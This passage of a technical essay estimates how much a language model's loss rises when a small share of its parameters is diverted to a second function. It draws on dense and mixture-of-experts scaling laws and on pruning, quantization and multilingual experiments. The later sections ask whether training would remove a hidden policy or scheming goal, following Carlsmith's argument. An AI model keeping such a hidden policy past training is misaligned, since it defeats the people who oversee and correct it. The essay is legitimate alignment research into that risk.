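If a second function takes the same share of everything, r stays constant and only the two terms with N_tot change. Writing I for the whole fourth term,

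S_tot + S_act = αa/N_tot^α + γI

If it takes whole experts, N_act stays constant, so r rises as N_tot falls. Substituting r = N_act/N_tot before differentiating gives

S_tot = αa/N_tot^α − λc/r^λ − (δ − γ)I

For the trillion-parameter example, r is 0.032. With Sarkar and colleagues' constants and G = 8, the value for the finest experts they trained, the law's first term is 0.468 nats, the sparsity term is 0.281 and the fourth term is 0.006. The first sensitivity is then 0.0490 + 0.0010 = 0.050 nats, so diverting 1% of everything would raise the loss by 0.00050 nats. The second is 0.0490 − 0.0351 − 0.0023 = 0.012 nats, so diverting 1% as whole experts would raise the loss by 0.00012 nats.

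This calculation holds G fixed. If G rose as we narrowed every expert by 1%, the formula would count the lost capacity partly as a benefit of finer experts.

The second result is fragile because it is a small difference between larger numbers. Moving λ across its published 95% interval, from 0.119 to 0.138, with the other constants fixed changes S_tot from 0.014 to 0.006. With full-width experts (G = 1) the result is −0.003, so the formula predicts that removing whole experts would slightly lower the loss. That is hard to believe, but it follows from the form of the law. The sparsity term grows without limit as r approaches zero, so at a fixed active count, adding experts must eventually raise the predicted loss.

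Sarkar and colleagues trained models with up to 79 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters. The example has about 13 times as many total parameters and 12 times as many active ones, though its sparsity is within their range. At those upper limits, the same formulas give 0.00065 and 0.00026 nats for a 1% diversion. They also trained larger models, with up to 250 billion parameters, but used them to check which designs did better than others, which doesn't test the slope directly.

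Abnar and colleagues' constants give a similar increase in loss for the first kind of diversion and a much larger one for the second. At a trillion parameters, their a/N_tot^α term is almost zero, and nearly all the remaining benefit of size comes from the fourth term, which is 0.365 nats. The sensitivities are 0.059 and 0.044, so a 1% diversion raises the loss by 0.00059 nats if it takes the same share of everything and by 0.00044 nats if it takes whole experts. Setting r to 0.02 instead, to allow for their different definition, changes both figures by less than 10%.

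The two fits give λ opposite signs. In Abnar and colleagues' fit, sparsity lowers the third term, so adding experts brings a benefit that the model loses when those experts are used for something else. In Sarkar and colleagues' fit, sparsity raises that term, which cancels most of the benefit of a larger total parameter count.

Abnar and colleagues regard their negative λ as confirming that sparser models predict better. However, they fitted the law to compute-optimal models, in which model size, data and sparsity change together. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the terms, much as runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters can't separate A from B in the dense formula. Sarkar and colleagues report a similar problem. Their data determined only two of their eleven constants individually, β and η. The rest lie on what they call a ridge, where the data determine only combinations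 of them.

There is also less evidence that Abnar and colleagues' law extrapolates well. It explained 99% of the variance in the runs they fitted, but 68% in held-out runs where only 2% of the experts were active. The example would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3,000 times their largest compute budget of 10^21.

### A law in active parameters and experts

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted dense and sparse models with one formula. It uses the active count and the number of experts per layer, E:

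L = aÊ^δ × N_act^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

Their constants are a = 35.91, α = −0.1889, δ = −0.2285, γ = 0.0098, b = 35.98, β = −0.1775, ω = 0.5529, ζ = −0.0259 and c = 1.3637. Ê is an adjusted number of experts, which allows for the overhead of having a few experts and the diminishing returns from having very many:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/2.0732 − 1/290.4521)^(−1)) + 1/290.4521

For any fixed number of experts E, the law reduces to the additive form, with constants and exponents that depend on E. In this fit, going from one expert (a dense model) to 32 changes the exponent on N_act from −0.182 to −0.156 and the exponent on D from −0.197 to −0.265. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyzes theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constants rather than the exponents.

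The trained models had at most 32 experts (E = 32) and ran one expert per token. With the same proportions, a model with 32 billion active parameters and 32 experts would have about 720 billion parameters in total. Reaching the trillion parameters in the example would take about 45 experts, more than any of the trained models had.

Diverting the same share of everything leaves E unchanged. Only the first term of the law responds, so

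S_tot + S_act = 0.1557 × 16.54/N_act^0.1557 = 0.060 nats

and a 1% diversion costs 0.00060 nats.

Diverting whole experts lowers E and leaves N_act unchanged. Diverting 1% of the total parameters removes about a third of one expert per layer, on average, and raises the loss by 0.00012 nats. At this size, the increase comes entirely from the data term. Because of the coefficient γ, adding experts lowers the parameter term by less as models grow, and above about 13 billion active parameters the formula predicts that adding experts raises that term slightly. Experts still help because the loss falls faster with training data when there are more of them.

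These results lie far outside the range of the runs used to fit the law. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, on at most 80 billion tokens. Compared with these maximums, the 720-billion-parameter model has 12 times the active parameters, about 140 times the total parameters and 190 times the training tokens.

The law also covers dense models, so we can use one fit to compare the sparse model with dense ones. S_N is 0.068 nats for a dense model of 32 billion parameters and 0.039 for one of 720 billion. The sparse model's S_N is 0.060, which is closer to the first and equals that of a dense model of about 66 billion parameters. At that size, diverting 1% of all parameters raises the loss by about 0.0003 nats under the dense formula with the Epoch constants. The comparison relies on a long extrapolation, but it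 suggests that for a diversion spread across all experts, the active parameter count is a better stand-in for N than the total.

### Comparing the estimates

The table shows how much a 1% diversion raises the loss, in nats, and how many extra training tokens would make up for it. S_D comes from each law's data term.

| Law | Same share of everything, nats | Whole experts, nats | Same share of everything, tokens | Whole experts, tokens |
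|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Epoch constants, N = total | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Dense, Epoch constants, N = active | 0.00037 | 0 | 3.3% | 0 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 0.00059 | 0.00044 | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues (720 billion total) | 0.00060 | 0.00012 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, G = 8 | 0.00050 | 0.00012 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The three sparse laws give similar values for the first kind of diversion, 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, but all three were fitted to much smaller models and their values may be too high. For a dense model of 405 billion parameters, Ludziejewski and colleagues' law gives S_N = 0.043, almost three times the value from the DeepMind runs. At a budget of 10^22 operations, the law's best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. That is fewer than five tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues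 trained Chinchilla on 20. Such a low ratio means that the law puts a high value on parameters relative to tokens.

For whole experts, the sparse laws give values that differ by a factor of almost four, and by more if the negative result for coarse experts is included. The two kinds of diversion differ by S_act, which is positive in every case in the table except the dense formula with N as the total. A positive S_act means that, at a given total size, a model with fewer active parameters predicts less well.

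Zhao and colleagues found that this holds only up to a point. They trained 446 sparse models of up to 3.4 billion parameters and checked their law on models of up to 9 billion. When the number of active experts and the proportion of shared ones are fixed, it has the form

L = a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/N_act^α + h × N_act/N_tot + ε

The fourth term rises with the active share. In their experiments, a higher N_act at a constant total meant larger but fewer experts, which eventually made predictions worse. Differentiating gives

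S_act = αc/N_act^α − h × N_act/N_tot

S_tot = αa/N_tot^α + h × N_act/N_tot

When the two are added, the terms with h cancel. At the active share that gives the lowest loss, S_act is zero, so both kinds of diversion would raise the loss equally. Zhao and colleagues put this share at 22% for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size and at about 20% for one with a trillion parameters. The active shares of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are far lower, so under this law, too, a diversion that lowers their active count raises the loss more than one that takes whole experts.

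The law of Liew and colleagues leads to a similar ranking with larger numbers. It has no irreducible loss:

L ∝ N_tot^(−0.052) × n^0.023 × k^(−0.018)

With n and k fixed, removing 1% of the parameters from every part of the model raises the loss by 0.052%. Removing 1% as whole experts also lowers n, and raises the loss by about 0.028%. For a loss of 2 nats, the increases are 0.0010 and 0.0006 nats. A trillion parameters is over 300 times the size of the paper's largest model, and the formula probably overstates both increases because it has no floor on the loss.

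### Exchange rates and always-active parameters

Part of the result for dense compute-optimal models carries over without any fitted constants. Suppose a developer fixes the number of experts and chooses the model's size and training length for a budget of C = 6 × N_act × D. A larger model then has proportionally more active and total parameters, so by the same argument as for dense models, the optimum satisfies

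S_tot + S_act = S_D

Diverting 1% of the parameters throughout the model is therefore equivalent to losing 1% of the training tokens, as in a dense model. If the 1% is diverted as whole experts instead, the equivalent loss is smaller, provided that S_act is positive. A sparse model trained past the compute-optimal point has a higher exchange rate, for the same reason that an over-trained dense model does.

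The two cases don't cover functions that sit only in the parts that always run, such as attention or a shared expert. In the example, a billion parameters are 0.1% of the total but 3.1% of the active count. With Sarkar and colleagues' constants and G = 8, diverting a billion parameters raises the loss by about 0.00001 nats if they are whole experts, 0.00005 if they are spread evenly over the model, and 0.0012 if they all come from always-active parts. With Abnar and colleagues' constants, the increases are 0.00004, 0.00006 and 0.0005.

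The same distinction affects Carlsmith's example, in which a simpler goal saves a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Under the dense formula, this saving was worth 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^−8 nats. If the million parameters were active on every token, it would be worth about 1.2 × 10^−6 nats under Sarkar and colleagues' law, a hundred times as much.

Loss may also understate what active parameters contribute. Abnar and colleagues compared sparser and denser models with the same pretraining loss. The models performed about equally well on most tasks, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token, though they did not test that explanation directly. If they are right, reducing the active count could impair some abilities more than would be expected from the rise in average loss.

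## Do experiments that take capacity away agree with the curves?

The estimates so far assume that a model with a fraction f of its N parameters diverted from prediction predicts text as well as a model that had (1 − f)N parameters from the start. The runs behind the scaling laws don't test this, because every model in them could use all its parameters for prediction. Four other kinds of experiment come closer to testing it: deleting parts of trained models, storing weights at lower precision, moving parameters from one component to another, and training one network on several tasks. When the capacity is missing throughout training, the results are broadly consistent with the additive form, and in three comparisons the predicted change in loss is within about 25% of the measured one. But when researchers delete weights that a trained model already relies on, the loss can rise hundreds of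 times more than the formula predicts.

### Removing layers from trained models

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that it passes to the next layer. If a block of layers barely changes this vector, the layers after it should still work when the block is gone. Gromov and colleagues looked for the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and joined the layers on either side.

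The layers of such a model are all about the same size, so deleting 20% of them removes about 20% of the parameters. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, the additive form with the Epoch constants predicts that the loss rises by 0.007 nats if 20% of the parameters are missing, by 0.022 if half are missing, and by 0.061 if 80% are missing.

Without further training, however, each model's loss jumped to the level of random guessing once enough layers were removed. This happened after removing about half the layers from the Llama-2 models, a third from Mistral-7B, a quarter from Phi-2 and a fifth from the Qwen models. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of 10.4 nats. Deleting about half of the largest model therefore raised its loss by roughly 8 nats, several hundred times the predicted 0.022.

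Gromov and colleagues then "healed" the models by finetuning them on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, the web text they also used to measure the loss. This brought the loss back to near its original level. After healing, the loss rose slowly and about linearly with the share of layers removed, and for Llama-2-70B it did not jump even at 80%.

Such a short finetuning run can't replace what half a model learned in pretraining. Gromov and colleagues think it mainly repairs the join, where a layer receives inputs it never saw in training. They also tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last. Before finetuning, this did far more damage than choosing the block carefully, but after finetuning the two methods gave almost the same loss. Most of the initial damage therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the remaining layers, which a model trained at the smaller size would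 not have.

The healed models still differ from the smaller models that the formula describes. A compute-optimal model with 35 billion parameters would train on about 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as the longest healing run used. Healing also trained only small add-on matrices, on top of weights rounded to 4 bits. Both limits should leave the loss higher than in a fully trained smaller model. But finetuning on the same kind of text as the test may have hidden some of the damage.

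The shape of the healed curve doesn't quite match the formula either. The additive form predicts that going from 60% to 80% removed adds 0.03 nats, over four times as much as removing the first 20%, but the measured loss rose at about the same rate throughout. Because the training differed, this is weak evidence against the formula, but the experiment can't confirm the predicted size of the increase.

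Layer pruning does show that a small change in average loss can come with very uneven changes in ability. After healing, Llama-2-70B kept nearly all of its score on MMLU until 40% to 50% of its layers were gone. Its scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell as soon as any layers were removed. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) finds that layer pruning also harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from spending more computation on an answer.

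### Removing experts

Researchers usually shrink mixture-of-experts models by removing whole experts, so the prediction depends on whether N is the total or the active parameter count. The dense formula predicts that halving a 235-billion-parameter model raises the loss by 0.015 nats if N is the total count, but leaves it almost unchanged if N is the active count.

Recent pruning studies mostly measure accuracy on tasks, so they can't test these figures directly. But they show that the effect of pruning depends heavily on which experts are removed. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. With random experts removed, the larger model solved between 1% and 27% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, depending on the level of pruning. The smaller model still solved between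 88% and 95% after it was pruned with a method that selects experts to minimize the change in each layer's output.

A scaling law has no variable for which parameters are missing. This matters less when a model is trained from scratch, because the remaining experts can learn what the missing ones would have learned. It matters more after training, when the experts have already specialized. The same study also adjusted the weights of the remaining experts to bring each layer's output closer to the original. This improved the results in 19 of 22 settings, and generally helped more when more experts had been removed.

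No single method of choosing which experts to remove works best for every model. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned two models for coding, one with 26 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, and compared five methods. The best method for one model did significantly worse on the other, whose own best method failed completely on the first model when more experts were removed. Tests on a single subject can also make experts look more dispensable than they are, since an expert that contributes nothing to code may still help predict other text.

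Pruned models can still keep much of their advantage over small ones. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. The pruned model averaged 64.3% on eight tasks, while the dense Qwen3-4B averaged 60.7%. This agrees with the evidence from sparse scaling laws that parameters have value even when they aren't used for a given token, but it doesn't show how well a model would have done if trained with half the experts from the start.

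### Lower precision as a smaller model

Quantization, which rounds a network's weights so that each takes fewer bits, gives a better comparison because researchers can do it during training as well as afterwards. The number of parameters stays the same, but each can store less information.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model trained at full precision. They trained 465 models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. When they rounded only the weights, the effective number of parameters that best fitted the losses was

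N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. They put N_eff into the additive form in place of N. This is the same substitution as (1 − f)N, with

f = e^(−P/γ)

so each extra bit reduces the lost fraction by a constant factor. If γ were 2.5 bits, for example, weights of 3 bits would be equivalent to losing 30% of the parameters, and weights of 8 bits to losing 4%.

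This tests whether the same f works for every model size and every amount of data. It doesn't measure f independently, because the fit chooses f to match the losses. Kumar and colleagues found that one formula followed the measured losses across their grid. They also rounded the activations (the signals between layers) and the stored values that attention uses. Each had its own factor of the same form as f, and the three factors could be multiplied together.

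Small models are useful for such tests because their loss changes more. With the Epoch constants, a 10% cut in parameters raises the loss of a 220-million-parameter model by 0.023 nats, about 14 times the increase in Llama 3.1 405B. But Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions only up to 1.7 billion parameters, and they assumed the additive form. Their good fit doesn't rule out a coupled form, in which f would matter more after longer training.

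Rounding the weights after training gives a different law. The increase in loss is then

δ = C × (D^a/N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where C, a, b and c are positive constants. The exponents a and b are similar, so the increase depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. The longer a model of a given size has trained, the more it suffers from the same rounding. Past some point, training on more text even makes the rounded model worse. Nothing like this can happen in the additive form, where more data always lowers the loss, whatever the number of parameters.

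Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so disturbing them does more harm. Gromov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the smaller models in their experiments tolerated less pruning. If this is right, removing trained capacity does the most harm in small, over-trained models, and a formula based on models trained at the reduced size will underestimate the damage most in those models.

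Later work supports an effective parameter count but not a universal value for each precision. *QuEST* (2025) also multiplies N by a factor in the additive form, but fits a separate factor for each precision. It uses a different rounding method during training and reports stable results down to 1 bit per weight and better scaling than in the earlier work. The lost fraction therefore depends on both the number of bits and how well the training method handles low precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective count, with a factor that approaches 1 as precision increases.

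The analogy is also open to doubt. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that existing precision laws fit poorly when numbers are rounded to a floating-point format, which uses some of the bits for an exponent. Other studies treat low precision as an extra error term added to the loss, instead of a reduction in N. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), both approaches are purely empirical and no unified theory settles which is right. If the extra error term is right, we can't learn much about the value of a parameter from experiments on precision.

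### Moving parameters to a lookup memory

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) reports experiments that reassigned parameters before training began. The researchers, from Peking University and DeepSeek, built a memory called Engram, a large table of vectors in which the network looks up entries using the last two or three tokens. A gate scales each vector by how well it suits the context, and the network adds the result to its internal signal. The network reads a fixed number of entries per token, so a larger table needs almost no extra computation.

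One set of experiments held the total and active parameter counts constant and moved some of the inactive parameters from experts to a memory. In models with 9.9 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, moving about 20% of the inactive parameters lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 nats. Moving about 60%, which reduced the number of experts from 99 to 43, gave about the same loss as having no memory. Smaller models with 5.7 billion parameters gave a similar U-shaped curve.

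A scaling law based only on the parameter counts and the number of tokens predicts no change here. The measured change was small, at most 0.014 nats between these two points, even though over half of all the parameters had moved. The memory was also helping to predict text, so this result doesn't show that a model can lose half its parameters with little increase in loss. Like Meta's curve of loss against model size at a fixed budget, this one is flat because each change lowers the loss in one way and raises it in another.

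Moving 20% of the inactive parameters takes 18% of the total away from the experts, and moving 60% takes 54%. If the moved parameters had done nothing useful, the Epoch constants, with the total count as N, predict that the loss would have risen by 0.012 and 0.050 nats respectively. Sarkar and colleagues' law for sparse models, with narrow experts (G = 8), gives 0.010 and 0.040. The loss did not rise noticeably when 60% was moved, so the memory must have made up for nearly all of the predicted 0.04 to 0.05 nats.

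### Three comparisons at different total sizes

The same paper has comparisons closer to what we need, because the total parameter count changes while the number of active parameters and the training data stay nearly the same. Cheng and colleagues trained both models in each pair from scratch, but in the table we treat the smaller model as the larger one with some parameters missing. The predictions use the additive form with the Epoch constants and N as the total parameter count.

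| Larger model | Smaller model | Share missing | Measured rise in loss | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 billion, with memory | 3 billion, without memory | 35% | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 39.5 billion, with large memory | 26.7 billion, with smaller memory | 32% | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 26.7 billion, mixture of experts | 4.1 billion, dense | 85% | 0.134 | 0.105 |

(Losses in nats per token on held-out text like the training data.)

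The predictions are between 22% too low and 21% too high. That is surprisingly close for constants from dense models that another company trained on different text with a different tokenizer. Some of the agreement is probably luck. On the Pile, a public collection of text, the measured rise in the second comparison was only 0.008 nats. Cheng and colleagues found that a memory of the same size helped less when they put it in a deeper layer, so these parameters are not interchangeable.

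Still, these are measured differences between trained models, so they give a slope without a fitted curve. The second comparison implies that removing memory parameters equal to 1% of the total would raise the loss by about 0.0003 nats in a model with some 30 billion parameters. The additive form gives 0.0004, but it would predict zero in all three comparisons if N were the active count. Cheng and colleagues also saw their largest model's advantage still growing at the end of training, as we would expect from a coupled form.

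They also switched off the memory in a trained model, which has a different effect from training a model without memory. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model kept only 29% of its original score, or about 15% of questions answered correctly. The dense model with 4.1 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens without any memory, answered 33% correctly. The larger model did worse because it relied on the memory for facts that the rest of the network had not learned. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, the larger model kept 81% to 93% of its score.

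### Several tasks in one network

Of the experiments that take capacity away, training a model on two tasks comes closest to giving it a second function, because parameters that serve only one task don't help with the other. If the second task takes a fraction f of the parameters, the additive form predicts that the coefficient A for the first task is multiplied by (1 − f)^(−α), while the exponent α and the irreducible loss stay the same.

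Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found this pattern in over 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Most models learned two language pairs, such as English to German and English to Chinese, with a fraction p of the training examples coming from one pair and the rest from the other. Fernandes and colleagues trained the models on enough text, and for long enough, that model size was the main limit on performance. They fitted a separate curve for each p. The exponent and the irreducible loss hardly varied, but the coefficient rose as p fell.

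They defined the effective number of parameters for a language pair as the size of a single-pair model with the same loss. As a share of N, this was the same at every model size, so a second task that used half of a small model's parameters also used half of a large one's. For translation out of English, the share was roughly p. A model trained equally on German and Chinese therefore translated into German about as well as a German-only model half its size. With the usual α of about 0.35, losing half the parameters would raise the parameter term by 27%.

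The two shares could also add up to more than the whole network. When German had only 5% of the training examples, its effective share was more than 15%, while the other language's was still about 95% or more, so some parameters must have been used for both. Sharing was stronger for translation into English, where a language pair with 5% of the examples had an effective share of over 30%. A second task can therefore use considerably more parameters than it takes away from the first. Surprisingly, Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference between related and unrelated languages.

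For ordinary next-token prediction, the capacity each language loses seems to be smaller. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, including 120 runs on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages with equal amounts of each. They fitted the loss in each language to

L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

where K is the number of languages and D counts only tokens in the language being tested. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, and the negative ψ means that each language needs less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

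To serve four times as many languages at the same loss with the least computation, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Model size N has to grow by a factor of r^(φ/α) when the number of languages grows by a factor of r, so the published factor of 1.4 implies that φ/α is about 0.24. By the same rule, a fixed model that serves K languages has an effective size of N × K^(−φ/α) for each language.

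| Languages | Effective share of parameters for each | Share if languages had nothing in common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 25% |
| 50 | 39% | 2% |

In this fit, each of two languages loses 15% of the model's effective size, compared with about 50% for translation out of English. Longpre and colleagues tested a different task, and not all their models were trained long enough for capacity to be the main limit. Their formula also has to separate the harm of sharing parameters from the benefit of sharing data. If it underestimates the benefit, it could underestimate the harm too. Its values are averages over many languages, and some pairs in the same study interfered much more than others.

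By the same formula, adding a fifty-first language to a model with fifty reduces the effective parameters for each existing language by another 0.5%. With the Epoch constants, this raises the loss in each existing language by only about 0.0003 nats for a model with 8 billion parameters, provided that the developer adds enough text to keep the amount per language the same.

A new language can share much of what the network has already learned about grammar and facts about the world, and a function with less in common with text prediction might take more capacity for the same complexity. Training also favours giving parameters to languages and translation tasks because learning them lowers the training loss, but it would not favour giving them to a hidden policy that only made prediction worse.

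## Would training select against a cost this small?

Diverting 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters raises the loss by about 0.00016 nats in the additive form and by about twice that in the Skaling law. A developer could hardly notice this increase, because two runs of the same training recipe usually differ by more. But gradient descent doesn't compare finished models, so an increase too small for a developer to measure could still affect which functions a network ends up with.

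### Variation between training runs

A training run's starting parameters and the order of its text both depend on random seeds, so changing only the seeds gives a model with a slightly different loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 nats when both the starting parameters and the text order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed.

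If these two sources of randomness added up independently, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Instead, either source alone produces nearly all the variation, which suggests that training amplifies even small disturbances until their effects are about the same size. Diverting some of the parameters would also be a disturbance, so a run with the diversion and a run without it would differ by roughly this much even if the diversion did not itself make the model worse.

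Validation loss seems to vary less between repeated runs of larger models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models three times with the same 4-bit method, using a trillion tokens per run. The largest gap in validation loss between two runs was 0.064% for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and about 0.04% for a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion. At a loss of about 2 nats, these gaps are 0.0013 and 0.0008 nats.

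The table compares measured variation in loss with the increase expected from diverting 1% of the parameters in a model of the same size, calculated with the Epoch constants. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* trained one of the small models with five seeds. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained another on three separately sampled pools of text, so the text differed too.

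| Parameters | Training text | Measured variation, nats | Cost of a 1% diversion, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 6 billion tokens | 0.0027 | 0.0035 |
| 300 million | 200 million tokens | 0.0082 | 0.0019 |
| 1.5 billion | 1 billion tokens, repeated | 0.0002 to 0.0032 | 0.0011 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |

(Variation is the standard deviation between runs, except for the 8-billion-parameter model, where it is the largest gap among three runs.)

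The increase in loss from a 1% diversion is broadly similar to the variation between runs, and both tend to be smaller in larger models. The variation also depends on the training settings. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, it was up to three times larger with a higher learning rate or a smaller batch. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 0.016 nats for models of 58 and 134 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found that training was highly consistent across 50 runs of small models, with a few outliers.

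It is unclear how much the loss of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would vary between training runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes retraining with different seeds as too expensive at large scale, and instead measures how much the last few checkpoints of a single run differ. If the 405-billion-parameter model varied by the same percentage as the 31.6-billion-parameter one, a developer would need about 60 runs with the diversion and 60 without for the difference in average loss to reach twice its standard error.

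In practice the developer has one run to compare with a scaling law's prediction. Videau and colleagues' predictions for held-out runs had average errors of 0.33% with the Skaling law and 0.81% with the additive form, even though those runs were inside the range of their SK-Grid experiments. For Llama 3.1 405B, 0.33% is about 0.006 nats, nearly 40 times the loss increase from diverting 1% of its parameters. Ordinary engineering choices can change the loss just as much. With the best 4-bit method that Agrusa and colleagues tested, the 8-billion-parameter model's training loss was almost 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training, about 40 times the increase from a 1% diversion in that model.

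### Why training can respond to a cost nobody can measure

At each step, gradient descent calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Apart from rounding, any nonzero derivative has an effect, however small it is. The derivatives are noisy because each step uses only a small batch of text. This noise is different from the variation between finished models, and much of it averages out over a run.

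Suppose a parameter has a constant slope g, the noise in each step has standard deviation σ, and the learning rate is η. After T steps, the slope has moved the parameter by ηgT, while the noise has typically moved it by ησ√T. The ratio of the two is

(g/σ) × √T

The 31.6-billion-parameter model trained for about 40,000 steps, so a slope 1/200 the size of the noise would have moved a parameter as far as the noise did. Optimisers such as AdamW also divide each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so how fast a parameter moves depends more on how consistent its slope is than on how large it is.

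Gains of this size are also normal in training. By the two fits to the DeepMind runs, the last 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training tokens lowered its loss by only 0.0001 to 0.0002 nats. So the small size of a 0.00016-nat increase in loss is not a good reason to think that training would leave it in place.

Training might still stop too early to remove it. Carlsmith calls the looseness of training "slack", and thinks that differences as small as 0.1% of a model's computation or 0.0001% of its parameters could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how early a developer stops training. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B partly support this, since stopping 1% earlier raises the loss about as much as diverting 1% of the parameters.

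### From the curve to a single model

A bigger problem is that S_N compares separately trained models. It implies that a model with all its parameters devoted to prediction would have a lower loss, but gradient descent has to reach that model from the current one by small changes. Training will reassign a parameter only if each small change along the way lowers the loss, or if noise carries the model past the changes that don't.

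A model with two parameters, a and b, shows the difference. Suppose its output is ab, the correct output is 1, and the loss is

L = (1 − ab)²

The derivatives are −2b(1 − ab) with respect to a and −2a(1 − ab) with respect to b. If both parameters are zero, both derivatives are zero and gradient descent leaves the parameters there, although any pair with ab = 1 would reduce the loss to zero. But if both start at 0.01, the derivatives are about −0.02 and the parameters grow, slowly at first, until their product is 1. A little noise is therefore enough for gradient descent to escape this kind of trap.

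Flat regions can last longer. Some networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is far below zero on all the training text, small changes to the weights feeding it don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is exactly zero. A circuit that acts only on a signal absent from training could depend on such a unit. Many current networks use smoother functions, whose slope there is very small but not zero.

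One view is that training steadily takes unhelpful circuits apart. A large network can change in billions of directions, and it seems unlikely that all of them are blocked. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Agrusa and colleagues' 31.6-billion-parameter runs, the shrinkage was 0.01% per step at the peak learning rate. A weight subject only to this decay would halve about every 7,000 steps and end the run at less than 5% of its original size. This pressure doesn't depend on S_N, although layers that rescale their signals can keep a circuit working after its weights have shrunk.

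Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility for schemers. A model might work out that it should do well in training and store that conclusion instead of deriving it each time. Once the stored conclusion produced good behaviour, training might preserve it and remove the goals that led to it.

The other view is that unhelpful circuits persist when removing them would require first raising the loss. Variation between runs gives this some support. The final losses of the two 8-billion-parameter runs that were furthest apart differed by about twice the increase expected from diverting 1% of parameters, so the worse run could still have improved by that much. This suggests that training can end without finding the best use of every parameter. It doesn't show that the worse run contained an idle circuit, because noise in the final steps could also explain the gap.

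Model size may matter here. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions diverged early in training, then slowly became more alike again, but only in larger models. This fits the idea that large networks are less likely to get stuck, but two networks can make similar predictions with different circuits. A more direct test would be to plant a useless circuit of known size in a partly trained model and track it as pretraining continues.

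I think the first view is more plausible for circuits that affect the model's output on ordinary text, because their parameters receive a gradient from the loss. For circuits that stay inactive throughout training, weight decay may be the main pressure, and S_N is of little use in predicting whether they survive.

### Networks of fixed size

Some critics reject arguments from simplicity altogether. Much of the theory behind these arguments ranks programs by length and treats shorter ones as more likely. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time the developer has already fixed. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters whether or not some of them implement a hidden policy, so a more complicated algorithm doesn't make the network larger.

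This is a good objection to applying results about program length directly to neural networks. It is less effective against Carlsmith's argument from freed parameters, which assumes only that the number of parameters is fixed. If a parameter's value has to suit a second function, training can't also set it to the value that is best for prediction. S_N estimates how much worse prediction gets as a result.

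The reply depends on the model being short of capacity. If extra parameters didn't improve prediction, a second function could use them without making prediction worse. For Llama 3.1 405B, the whole undercapacity term is less than 0.05 nats in the fits, so a second function would compete with prediction for parameters, but only weakly, and less so as models grow.

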